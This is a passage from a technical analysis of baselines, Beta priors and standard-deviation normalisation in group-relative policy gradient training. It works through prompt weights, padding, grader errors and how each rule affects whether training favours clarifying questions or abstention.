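The pairwise form also limits how much any prior can improve the gradient. Zhou and colleagues show that the leading term of the leave-one-out estimator's error, of order 1/G, equals the error of an estimator that uses the true success rate p as its baseline. Only the remainder, of order 1/G², comes from estimating the baseline. If we ignore the lengths of the score vectors, as the usual criterion does, the average squared advantage is p(1 − p) · G/(G − 1) with the leave-one-out mean as the baseline and p(1 − p) with the true success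 rate. A perfect prior could therefore remove an eighth of that noise in a group of eight, or a quarter in a group of four. The choice of baseline does not affect the noise from sampling prompts.

### Rules based on the number of successes

Many published methods do not apply one fixed prior to all groups, so the first proof does not cover them. A broader result covers them if rewards are 0 or 1, the rollouts are independent, and each advantage depends only on the rollout's own reward and the number of successes in its group.

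Let k be the number of successes among the other G − 1 rollouts. Let A⁺(k) be the advantage that the rule gives rollout i if it succeeds, and A⁻(k) the advantage if it fails. Because the reward is 0 or 1, both cases fit in one formula:

A_i = A⁻(k) + r_i · (A⁺(k) − A⁻(k))

Hold k fixed, multiply by the score of rollout i, and average over that rollout's possible responses. The first term gives zero and the second gives A⁺(k) − A⁻(k) times ∇p. Independence matters here, since it means that fixing k does not change the distribution of rollout i. Averaging over k gives

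E[A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x)] = W(p) · ∇p, where W(p) = E[A⁺(k) − A⁻(k)]

The prompt weight W(p) is the mean advantage of a success minus the mean advantage of a failure. Because W(p) is a single number for each prompt, a rule of this kind can change the size of a prompt's expected gradient but not its direction, unless W(p) is negative, which reverses the gradient.

Davis and Recht published this result, with the same conditioning argument, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). They then treat W as the derivative of a function h, which makes W(p)∇p the gradient of h(p), so training maximises the average of h(p) over prompts instead of the average of p. For plain centred advantages, h(p) is (1 − 1/G)p. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an h close to the arcsine of √p.

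When the advantage is r_i minus a baseline b(s) that depends on the group's total number of successes s, the weight takes a simpler form. A success with k other successes has baseline b(k + 1), and a failure has b(k), so

W(p) = 1 − E[b(k + 1) − b(k)]

The weight is 1 minus the average increase in the baseline when one more rollout succeeds. With a Beta prior, every increase is 1/(G + κ), so the weight is the same for every p. As shown earlier, unequal increases rule out a Beta prior. They also make the weight depend on p.

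Padding only unanimous groups with Beta(1,1), as in AERO, gives steps of 0.025 at both ends and 0.125 elsewhere. In a group of eight the weight is

W(p) = 0.875 + 0.1 · [(1 − p)⁷ + p⁷]

This is 0.96 at p = 0.02 and 0.88 at p = 0.5, so the hard prompt gets about 10% more weight than the even one. The formula covers only the padding, not AERO's extra sampling and removal of rollouts.

| Rule, G = 8 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.98 |
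|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| One pseudo-success in every group | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Beta(1,1) in every group | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Beta(1,1) in unanimous groups only | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.877 | 0.962 |
| Constant 0.1 after eight failures | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Rejection sampling | 7.46 | 5.70 | 1.99 | 1.02 |

Rejection sampling, in the last row, averages the scores of the correct responses and ignores the wrong ones. Davis and Recht show that it approximately maximises log p. It weights the hardest prompt in the table more than seven times as heavily as the easiest, so the distortions from padding are mild by comparison.

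It is less clear which weighting is best. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. They also note that a model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly with probability 1 has the same optimum under every increasing h. The weighting matters before training reaches the optimum, and when a limited model can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others.

### How much signal comes from failed groups

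When every rollout in a group fails, *EBPO*'s shrinkage baseline still gives a non-zero gradient, but changes in other groups offset most of what that gradient adds to the expected update. Padding is often presented as a way to recover a lost signal from these all-fail groups. *EBPO*, for example, includes a theorem that describes their gradient as "non-zero (informative)".

With one pseudo-success, G = 8 and p = 0.02, each failure in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of −0.111. The average score of a failure is −∇p/(1 − p), because the score averages to zero over all responses. Lowering the probability of failures therefore raises p slightly on average. The next table divides the expected gradient, in multiples of ∇p, between groups with and without a success.

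| Groups | Share of groups | Contribution without padding | Contribution with one pseudo-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No success | 85.1% | 0 | 0.096 |
| At least one success | 14.9% | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| Total | 100% | 0.875 | 0.889 |

The failed groups gain 0.096 and the others lose 0.083, for a net gain of 0.014. In a group with one success, padding cuts the success's advantage from +0.875 to +0.778. The larger penalty on the seven failures offsets little of this cut, because a rare success has a far larger average score than a failure. Even after the cut, an average group with one success moves the model about 45 times as far along ∇p as an average failed group.

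The padded baseline, (s + 1)/9, is s/9 plus a constant 1/9. The constant supplies the entire penalty in failed groups, but subtracting a constant from every reward never changes the expected gradient. The small net gain comes from dividing s by 9 instead of 8. Adding one pseudo-failure instead gives a baseline of s/9, which has the same effect on the expected gradient but gives failed groups no signal.

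If the model cannot solve a prompt, its success rate p is at its minimum of zero, so ∇p is zero and the expected policy gradient W(p)∇p is zero under any of these rules. Every rollout fails and receives a penalty, so individual updates still move the model, but these movements are noise that averages to zero over many samples.

Padding only unanimous groups avoids the loss in mixed ones, so the weight at p = 0.02 rises to 0.96, which increases the expected signal by only about a tenth. The constant baseline of 0.1 in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* behaves the same way at G = 8. At G = 16, its weight at p = 0.02 is 1.01, because at that group size the baseline falls from 0.1 to 0.0625 when a first success appears.

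These priors therefore do not change whether a prompt's average update favours cautious actions. With or without padding, the average update favours asking in the flight example where asking always earns a reward, and attempting in the example where the grader credits only one question in twenty. A single update from eight rollouts can differ greatly from this average, particularly if none of them includes a question.

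### Bias among the groups that are kept

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion. An early version of the paper called the estimator "inherently biased", with advantages that are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. Their theorem compares the group-relative advantage r_i minus the group mean with the ideal advantage r_i − p, and it considers only mixed groups. The average group mean is then

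E[group mean | mixed] = (p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G)

At p = 0.02 and G = 8, the expected mean of a mixed group is 0.134. A mixed group of eight has at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125 and exceeds the success rate on any prompt with p below 0.125. On average, the mean of a mixed group exceeds p by at most 1/G. The average difference is zero at p = 0.5 and negative above it.

The theorem is correct and does not conflict with the rescaling proof. The revised text states that over all groups, not just mixed (non-degenerate) ones, the group mean equals p on average and the average error in the advantage is zero. Its conclusion now describes a bias conditional on the group being mixed.

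Even the unconditional statement is about the advantage, not the gradient. Averaged over all groups, the centred advantages of successes and failures are each 7/8 of their ideal values. The advantage is therefore too low for successes and too high for failures, and these errors cancel when averaged over all rollouts. They do not cancel in the gradient, which multiplies them by different scores, so the expected gradient keeps the factor of 7/8.

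Hard prompts have the same weight as all others in the expected policy gradient, although Yang, Chen and colleagues infer that training learns too little from them. By their formulas, the average advantage of a success in mixed groups at p = 0.02 is +0.858, compared with an ideal +0.98, and that of a failure is −0.133, compared with an ideal −0.02. But successes make up 13.4% of the rollouts in those groups, although the policy produces them only 2% of the time. The expected gradient of a mixed group is therefore 0.875/0.149, or 5.9 times ∇p, and this surplus exactly offsets the groups that contribute nothing.

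The relative weights of prompts can change depending on how the training program replaces a discarded unanimous group. If it draws a different prompt at random, the weights stay equal, because a hard prompt appears less often in the final batch but has a larger average gradient when it does. If it keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, every prompt appears equally often, so a prompt with p = 0.02 has a weight of 5.9 and one with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.88.

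### What HA-DW changes

To correct the conditional bias, Yang, Chen and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches. The update gives more weight to the newest batch when recent estimates have varied more. For each group, the method measures how far the group mean lies from C and multiplies each advantage by

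Φ = λ · exp(± |group mean − C|)

where λ is a constant. If the group did worse than C, the sign is positive for successes and negative for failures. If it did better, the signs are reversed. With C = 0.5, λ = 1 and one success in eight, the success's centred advantage rises from +0.875 to +1.27, and each failure's shrinks from −0.125 to −0.09.

Since Φ depends only on the group's rewards and a number fixed before the batch, the formula for W(p) applies. With the same settings, the weight is 1.24 at p = 0.02, 0.89 at p = 0.5 and 1.24 at p = 0.98. HA-DW therefore increases the weight of very easy prompts as much as very hard ones, though the early version described it as suppressing the advantage on easy prompts. It does reduce the advantage of the many successes on those prompts, but it also enlarges the penalty on a rare failure, and the larger penalty has more effect on the expected gradient.

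The relative weight on hard and easy prompts depends on C. At C = 0.3, the weight approaches 1.04 on the hardest prompts and 1.55 on the easiest, so training a weak model would concentrate on prompts it already handles well. These weights are for centred advantages, but the GRPO runs in the paper also divide by the standard deviation, which favours both extremes further.

HA-DW raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms. With GRPO and Qwen3-4B-Base, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7. Replacing C with a fixed threshold still gave 47.8 to 48.1, so most of the gain did not depend on tracking the model's history. These results suggest that the reweighting helps on these tasks, but they do not show that it helps by removing a bias, because the centred gradient already had no bias between hard and easy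 prompts. Yang, Chen and colleagues say that HA-DW does not recover gradients from unanimous groups.

### Where the results fail

If the prior's κ or m depends on the group's own rewards, the rescaling proof no longer holds, although W(p) can still describe the result. *V0.5*, for example, sets the weight on its prediction according to the gap between the prediction and the group mean. With a prediction of 0.5 and a fixed group of eight rollouts, W(p) is 0.85 at p = 0.02 and 0.94 at p = 0.5, so hard prompts get relatively less weight.

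When the prior comes from the whole batch, a rollout's own reward usually contributes very little to it. *EBPO* updates its running statistics with the current batch before using them, and estimates the resulting bias at order 1/T after T training steps. But it then subtracts the batch's average advantage from every advantage. Because the shrinkage weight w is the same for all prompts at a given step, this subtraction cancels the running average reward, and the effective baseline is (1 − w) times the group mean plus w times the current batch mean. In a batch of 64 groups of eight, the rollout's own reward therefore enters the baseline through the batch mean with weight w/512, however long training lasts.

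If the pseudocount κ varies by prompt, each prompt has its own factor, 1 − 1/(G + κ), which lies between 1 − 1/G and 1. At G = 8, a prompt whose history gives κ = 8.6 has a factor of 0.94, and one with only the fitted prior, κ = 0.63, has a factor of 0.88. The largest possible ratio between two prompts' factors is 1.14 at G = 8 and 2 at G = 2. A leave-one-out baseline removes the difference between prompts, provided that κ is also computed without the rollout's own reward.

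**Stale samples.** The average score is zero only for samples from the policy whose score we compute. In the one-parameter logistic model, if the rollouts come from a policy with p = 0.30 and an update has since raised p to 0.35, the average score is −0.05. A constant baseline of 0.5 should not change the expected gradient, but here it adds 0.025 to a gradient of 0.195 and pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved. Weighting each rollout by the ratio of its new to its old probability restores the zero average.

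Clipping removes some of those corrected terms. It drops the term for a response with a positive advantage if that response has become much more likely, and the term for a response with a negative advantage if that response has become much less likely. The baseline sets the sign of the advantage, so with clipping it also affects which terms are removed. In a failed group, padding turns eight zero advantages into eight negative ones, and the lower clipping limit then applies to all of them.

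Samples can be off-policy even before the first update, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same response. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured the ratios between these probabilities for a tool-using agent with two billion parameters. An exact ratio averages 1 over the samples, but after ratios above 3 were set to zero, the remaining ones averaged between 0.33 and 0.48.

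The formula for W(p) requires that rewards take only two values, because a straight line can fit any function of two values. With three values, a nonlinear scaling rule can reverse the direction of the gradient. Suppose a clarifying question always earns 0.3, while an attempt earns 1 with probability 0.45 and otherwise 0, so attempting has the higher average reward. In groups of two, dividing by the population standard deviation turns every unequal pair of rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. When a group contains one question and one attempt, the question has the higher reward 55% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.10 and training favours asking. Centred advantages without the division favour the attempt, with or without a fixed prior.

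In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between automatic checkers' errors on answers in the same group, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with this correlation carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. However, the correlation was calculated across all prompts, and some prompts have answers that are harder to check than others. As Xin acknowledges, these differences can produce a strong correlation in the pooled data even if errors are independent on each prompt.

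Rollouts for a single prompt can also be truly dependent, as when they all share the same random tool failures or grading errors. Sakib proves that the leave-one-out gradient is still unbiased in this case, and that the centred gradient keeps its factor of (G − 1)/G. The proof is to hold the shared event fixed, apply the usual argument, and then average over events. The same steps work for a fixed prior. If a grader crash marks a whole group of correct answers as wrong, a pseudo-success penalises all of them, but the effect on the gradient averages to zero over many such groups. Without padding, the group would contribute nothing to the gradient, so padding adds noise.

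Rules with a variable weight are more sensitive to how grader errors are distributed across groups. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers on a prompt with p = 0.98, and a method applies a Beta(1,1) prior only to unanimous groups. If the errors affect whole groups, the weight is 0.96. If they affect answers independently, the observed success rate is 0.88, fewer groups are unanimous, and the weight is 0.92.

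The proofs fail more seriously when one response affects another's reward, as in the video method that rewards agreement between responses. The other rewards then depend on rollout i, so leaving out rollout i's own reward no longer makes the baseline independent of that rollout. All of these results also concern the reward the grader assigns. If a checker rejects every correct answer written as a fraction, an unbiased gradient trains the model to avoid fractions.

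## Shrinking the standard deviation

*NGRPO* and several other methods include pseudo-observations in the standard deviation as well as in the mean. A fixed prior in the mean alone multiplies every prompt's expected gradient by the same factor, regardless of the prior mean. When the same prior also enters the standard deviation, that factor varies with the prompt's success rate and depends on the prior mean, so the choice of prior changes what training optimises.

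### How padding limits the largest advantages

In a group with success fraction q, 0/1 rewards have mean q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)). A success lies 1 − q above the mean and a failure lies q below it, so dividing gives

success: (1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

failure: −q/√(q(1 − q)) = −√(q/(1 − q))

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the same derivation, and *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets the result as scaling by the prompt's difficulty. The rarer an outcome is within its group, the larger its advantage. A lone success in a group of size G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of sixteen. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage can exceed this limit, whatever the rewards.

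If the pseudo-observations are themselves 0s and 1s, padding replaces q with the padded mean (s + κm)/(G + κ) in both formulas. A lone success then gets

√((G − 1 + κ(1 − m)) / (1 + κm))

When only one response in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 1.87 with one pseudo-success, 2 with the rule of succession, and 2.83 with one pseudo-failure. Pseudo-successes therefore limit the advantage of a rare success. By symmetry, pseudo-failures limit the penalty for a rare failure.

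For one success in eight, the padded group has two ones and seven zeros, with a mean of 0.222 and squared deviations that sum to 1.556. The formula in Nan and colleagues' paper divides this sum by nine, which gives a standard deviation of 0.416 and advantages of +1.87 and −0.53. The paper reports +1.76 and −0.50, which come from dividing by eight, as the sample standard deviation does. With either divisor, padding cuts the success's advantage by 29%. The calculations below use the formula as printed.

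Padding can widen a group's spread in two ways. If the group's rewards have mean r̄ and variance s², and the pseudo-observations have mean m and variance v, the padded variance is

(G · s² + κ · v)/(G + κ) + Gκ(r̄ − m)²/(G + κ)²

The first term is a weighted average of the two variances. The second measures how far the group's mean is from the prior's. For eight failures and one pseudo-success, the first term is zero and the second is 8/81, so the standard deviation is 0.314. Dividing by this changes each failure's advantage from −0.111 to −0.354.

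A method can also use only the first term and keep the group's own mean. The resulting pooled variance shrinks s² towards v, but every advantage in a unanimous group is still zero.

When all the real rewards are the same, dividing by the standard deviation can make the chosen values of the virtual rewards irrelevant, so that only their number and relative spacing matter. In the method of He and colleagues, the largest virtual reward after a complete failure is 0.1. Changing it to 0.01 would reduce both the padded mean and the padded standard deviation tenfold, leaving every advantage the same. With six virtual rewards, each response gets −0.73 in a group of eight failures and +0.73 in a group of eight successes, although the centred values are −0.025 and +0.214. Similarly, in the video method of Li, Duan and colleagues, three agreeing responses each get +0.58 whether their shared reward is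 1 or 0.1.

The number of pseudo-observations matters much more. Yang, Wang and colleagues show that adding k zeros to G successes gives each success an advantage of

√(k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)))

when the code uses the sample standard deviation. This is 0.47 for two zeros and 0.58 for three in a group of eight, and it grows without limit as k rises. They found that the larger advantages did not improve performance.

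### Prompt weights after division

The formula for the prompt weight W(p) still applies when advantages are divided by the standard deviation, so the weight is the gap between a success's advantage and a failure's, averaged over k, the number of successes among the other seven rollouts.

At p = 0.02, the probability that none of the other seven succeeds is 0.868. In that case, without padding, a success gets an advantage of 2.65 and a failure gets 0, so the gap is 2.65. With one pseudo-success, a success gets 1.87 and a failure gets −0.35, so the gap is 2.22. The probability that exactly one of the seven succeeds is 0.124, and the gap is then 2.11 without padding and 1.95 with it. Averaging over all eight values of k gives a weight of 2.57 without padding and 2.19 with it. The next table repeats the calculation for other priors.

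| Divisor, G = 8 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.98 | Weight at 0.02 ÷ weight at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Group's standard deviation | 2.57 | 2.33 | 1.86 | 2.57 | 1.39 |
| One pseudo-success in mean and divisor | 2.19 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 2.75 | 1.17 |
| Beta(1,1) in mean and divisor | 2.29 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 2.29 | 1.23 |
| One pseudo-failure in mean and divisor | 2.75 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 1.46 |
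| Pooled variance (κ = 2, v = 0.25) | 2.31 | 2.15 | 1.83 | 2.31 | 1.26 |

The last column matters most because the learning rate cannot change it. Ordinary GRPO gives the hard prompt 39% more weight than the even one. A pseudo-success reduces this difference to 17%, although its purpose in *NGRPO* is to help the model learn from problems it fails. A pseudo-failure increases the relative weight of hard prompts, even though it gives failed groups no signal.

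At p = 0.02, adding a pseudo-success raises the contribution of failed groups from 0 to 0.31 but lowers that of groups with at least one success from 2.57 to 1.88, so the total weight falls. Without division by the standard deviation, the gain from failed groups slightly exceeded the loss from the other groups. Division reverses this because the pseudo-success also increases the divisor in mixed groups.

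Padding only unanimous groups, as He and colleagues do, avoids this loss. With six virtual rewards added to each such group, the weight at p = 0.02 rises from 2.57 to about 3.20. They describe the change to the gradient as a bias worth accepting when the alternative is no gradient. With 0/1 rewards, that bias affects only the relative weights of prompts.

These weights are much flatter than the usual large-group formula suggests. As G grows, the weight under ordinary GRPO approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 7.1 at p = 0.02. With groups of eight, the weight is only 36% of that, because most groups contain no success. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, which took its starting success rates from the Big-Math collection, dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the total gradient going to prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 14.3% to 17.0%. The large-group formula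 predicts a much larger increase, from 13.9% to 24.7%.

### Whether rare successes deserve the extra weight

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the extra weight speeds up learning. The paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p, as a function of the model's parameters, is at most a constant times p(1 − p). When p(1 − p) is small, the gradient therefore changes slowly and a larger step is safe. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these prompts larger steps. The proof assumes a simplified policy and one correct answer per question, and the faster convergence derived for GRPO also requires that updates on different prompts do not interfere.

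Their experiments partly support this. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the division scored about 3 points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones after 300 steps than the same model trained without it, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the two versions' final scores were within one standard deviation of each other across three runs. Ge and colleagues expected this, since the division can help only if the prompts that still give a signal differ in variance.

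Bay and Yearick also found faster progress on hard prompts. In their simulated run, the hardest quarter of prompts averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But at G = 8 the division also at least doubles the weight of every prompt, so part of the gap comes from larger steps on all prompts, unless the learning rates offset this.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* argues the opposite, that a rare success may be luck. If a model guesses on a question with four options, sixteen attempts produce four successes on average, so a group with only one success has done worse than chance. GRPO still gives that success an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible in a group of sixteen. The problem extends beyond multiple choice. In a training set of about 7,400 mathematics problems, 56% had answers from a small set such as the integers from −10 to 10, and always answering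 "2" would have scored 2.7%.

A pseudo-success would lower the advantage of 3.87 to 2.74. However, dividing by the standard deviation has only a modest effect on four-option guessing on average. A guesser succeeds 25% of the time, and only 5% of its groups of sixteen contain exactly one success. By the large-group formula, the division gives such a prompt about 15% more weight than one with a 50% success rate. Most of the incentive to guess would remain without the division, because it comes from the grader, which gives a lucky answer the same reward as a reasoned one.

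The paper's own remedy, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage c and every failure −c times the ratio of successes to failures. A lone success therefore gets no extra reward, but if seven of eight rollouts succeed, the one failure gets −7c. The magnitude of an advantage is independent of the group's composition only for successes. With c = 1 and unanimous groups discarded, W(p) is about 1.0 at p = 0.02, 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 6.6 at p = 0.98. The rule thus favors easy prompts, nearly the opposite of rejection sampling, which puts most of its weight on hard ones.

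In mathematics training, SignBalance beat GRPO by an average of 2.4 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1.0 point with a 3-billion-parameter model. Comparing RLOO with Dr. GRPO gives a rough measure of the noise in these results. Their advantages differ only by a factor of 16/15 at this group size, yet their averages were about half a point apart at both model sizes. Some of that gap may come from how Dr. GRPO treats response length, but gaps of this size are weak evidence that one advantage formula is better than another.

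The dispute matters for cautious actions because the group's rewards look the same whether a success came from luck or from a good action that the model rarely samples. In the flight-booking example, suppose only a clarifying question earns a reward and the model asks one in 2% of rollouts. If a group has a single success, that response is the most useful one in it. A model guessing among fifty possible answers also succeeds 2% of the time and produces the same pattern of rewards. Any rule that uses only counts must therefore raise or lower the weights on the lucky guess and the clarifying question together.

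### Penalties for wrong answers

Graders that allow abstention often use three rewards, so the divisor can reverse the direction of training, as in the earlier example of a question that always earned 0.3. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. The model's answers are right 60% of the time, so answering earns

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

on average, and abstaining is better.

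Now take groups of two in which the model rarely abstains, so an abstention nearly always shares its group with an answer. If the answer is right, the rewards are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets −0.5/0.5 = −1. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are 0 and −3, with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the abstention gets +1. Its average advantage is

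0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2

so training discourages abstention. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, division in groups of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The abstention loses by 1 more often than it wins by 3, and the division makes both margins equal.

A prior variance restores some of the difference. The variance of the rewards for answering is 0.6 × 0.4 × 4² = 3.84. Giving this value the weight of two pseudo-observations in the pooled formula leads to these steps:

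1. If the answer is right, the pooled variance is (2 × 0.25 + 2 × 3.84)/4 = 2.045, the divisor is 1.43 and the abstention gets −0.5/1.43 = −0.35.
2. If the answer is wrong, the pooled variance is (2 × 2.25 + 2 × 3.84)/4 = 3.045, the divisor is 1.745 and the abstention gets 1.5/1.745 = +0.86.
3. The average is 0.6 × (−0.35) + 0.4 × 0.86 = +0.13.

Training now correctly encourages abstention. It still does when the prior is also included in the mean, as two pseudo-observations that average −0.6. A rare abstention then gets an average advantage of +0.25, compared with +0.03 for an answer.

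Very little shrinkage is enough here. The average advantage changes sign when κ times the prior variance reaches 0.83, so with a prior variance of 3.84, 0.22 pseudo-observations are enough. But the prior has to come from rewards on a similar scale. Rewards of 0 or 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so if the prior came from prompts with those rewards, two pseudo-observations would bring the product to at most 0.5, and training would still discourage abstention.

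Larger groups also reduce the error. With one abstention and seven answers, the abstention's average advantage is +0.22 at 60% accuracy even without a prior. Answering is worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, but under ordinary division training starts to favour answering at 50% in groups of two and at about 67% in groups of eight. In groups of eight, training therefore still goes in the wrong direction between about 67% and 75%. At 70%, answering earns −0.2 on average, yet the abstention's average advantage is −0.10. This negative average comes mostly from groups in which all seven answers are right, where the rewards vary so little that the abstention gets −2.65. Two pseudo-observations with a variance of 3.84 reduce that penalty to −0.95 and raise the average to +0.04.

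*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found a related distortion in larger groups. The paper calculated the mix of two answers at which training would settle under a reward for diverse answers. In groups of four, dividing by the standard deviation lowered one answer's calculated share from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

Shrinkage cannot protect a group from one extreme reward. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* shows that a single reward far from the rest inflates the standard deviation until the other responses have almost the same advantage. With a fixed prior variance, the pooled divisor still grows in proportion to the outlier, and with eight rollouts and two pseudo-observations it would be only about 11% smaller than the ordinary standard deviation.

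### Other choices of divisor

The simplest alternative is not to divide by the standard deviation. In the three-reward example, the abstention's average advantage is then 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1.5 = +0.3, half of its true lead of 0.6 because each group has two members. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms that without division the objective is the average success rate. *SPPO* also leaves out the division. It samples one response per prompt and subtracts a value model's prediction, so it has no group from which to compute a standard deviation.

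Nan and colleagues give a reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. Training could collapse with a method they tested that gave every failure a fixed advantage of −1 and every success +0.1. They conclude that learning from entirely failed groups seems to require normalised advantages. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that large fixed penalties are dangerous. Without division, adding one pseudo-success to a group of eight failures gives each failure an advantage of −0.111, a smaller penalty than the −0.354 it gets with division.

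As a compromise, *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch. This is the limit of the pooled formula as κ grows, with v estimated from the batch. Every prompt in a step has the same divisor, so their relative weights stay equal, and a rare abstention keeps its positive advantage.

The batch-wide divisor changes from step to step. If every group is evenly split, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are ±1. If 80% of groups are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, the standard deviation falls to 0.22 and the advantages in the split groups rise to ±2.24. These larger advantages partly make up for the missing signal from the unanimous groups, but they also make the update depend more heavily on a few groups.

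Davis and Recht analyse another form of shrinkage, adding a small constant to the standard deviation, which many programs already do. As the constant grows, differences between groups' standard deviations matter less, and the objective moves from the arcsine of √p towards p. A constant of about 0.3 would therefore act much like a strong prior on the divisor, while the tiny values commonly used have almost no effect on mixed groups.

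Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *BNPO*, use a Beta distribution in the divisor in a different way. They fit a Beta(a, b) distribution to the batch's success rates by matching the mean and variance of the group means. Each advantage is then

(r − q) / f(q)

where q is the group's success fraction and f is the density of a Beta(1 + a/3, 1 + b/3) distribution. If f is Beta(1,1), its density is constant and the formula reduces to no division. If f is Beta(3/2, 3/2), its density is proportional to √(q(1 − q)) and the formula reduces to GRPO. They prove that their choice of parameters gives the smallest gradient variance within this family, if the length of the score is unrelated to the size of the advantage.

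That proof compares estimators with different expected gradients, so the one with the lowest variance is not necessarily the best estimate of ∇J. For the distribution Koyluoglu fitted to Qwen3-4B, the divisor would be Beta(1.11, 1.10), which is almost flat. In groups of eight, a prompt with p = 0.02 would then get 8% more weight than one with p = 0.5, compared with 39% under GRPO.

*BNPO* estimates a distribution from many prompts, as empirical Bayes does, but it does not shrink the standard deviation. Suppose every prompt has a success rate of 0.5. Group means still vary by chance, and with eight rollouts, fitting the distribution to them gives a = b = 3.5. A group with one success then differs from an even group only by chance, so shrinkage would move its divisor towards the even group's. *BNPO* instead scales that group's centred advantages by 2.6 times as much as an even group's, while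 GRPO scales them by 1.5 times as much.

The method also works only with 0/1 rewards. For other rewards, Xiao and colleagues split the reward into several 0/1 parts, normalise each separately and average the results. The penalty example would need one part for being correct and another for not being wrong. An equal average would lose the threefold penalty, so the second part would need three times the weight of the first.

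Direct comparisons show small differences. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Xiao and colleagues report average scores on four mathematics benchmarks of 39.5 for *BNPO*, 38.9 without division and 38.4 for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 48.0, 47.1 and 47.1. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs without the division or the usual length normalisation, against 0.526 with the standard formula. All these tests used mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, for which the divisor can only change how much weight each prompt gets. The results therefore do not test the reversal that a penalty for wrong answers can cause.

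## Testing the effect on rarely rewarded cautious actions

A fixed prior rescales the average update without changing its direction. Individual updates can still differ, because each comes from a few rollouts and changes the policy that generates the next ones. If a model asks a question in 2% of its rollouts, 85% of groups of eight contain no question. Those groups provide no evidence about the reward for asking one, and no prior can supply it, because a prior only affects how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the responses in the group.

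### What each prior does to each kind of group

Suppose a model asks a question in 2% of rollouts and books a flight in the rest. On an ambiguous request for a flight to "Portland", only asking is rewarded, so the success rate is 0.02. On a clear request for "Portland, Oregon", bookings are rewarded 90% of the time and asking is not, so the success rate is 0.882.

A prior is optimistic for a prompt if its mean m is above the prompt's success rate, and pessimistic if m is below it. One pseudo-success is optimistic for both requests, and one pseudo-failure is pessimistic for both. The rule of succession adds one of each, so its mean is 0.5, which is optimistic for the ambiguous request and pessimistic for the clear one.

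The table shows how strongly one group of eight rollouts pushes the log-odds of asking. Each entry is the sum of advantage times score over the group, where the score is 0.98 for a question and −0.02 for a booking. The advantages are centred but not divided by a standard deviation. The entries were calculated, not measured from a trained model.

| Group of eight | No padding | One pseudo-success | One of each | One pseudo-failure |
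|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: eight failed bookings | 0 | +0.018 | +0.016 | 0 |
| Ambiguous: one rewarded question, seven failed bookings | +0.875 | +0.793 | +0.812 | +0.887 |
| Clear: eight successful bookings | 0 | 0 | −0.016 | −0.018 |
| Clear: one failed question, seven successful bookings | −0.875 | −0.887 | −0.812 | −0.793 |

On the ambiguous request, an optimistic prior makes asking slightly more likely after eight failed bookings, but it also reduces how much a rewarded question increases the probability of asking. On the clear request, 37% of groups contain eight successful bookings. A pessimistic prior then makes booking more likely and asking less likely, which is correct because questions earn nothing on this request. The rule of succession makes asking more likely on the ambiguous request and less likely on the clear one.

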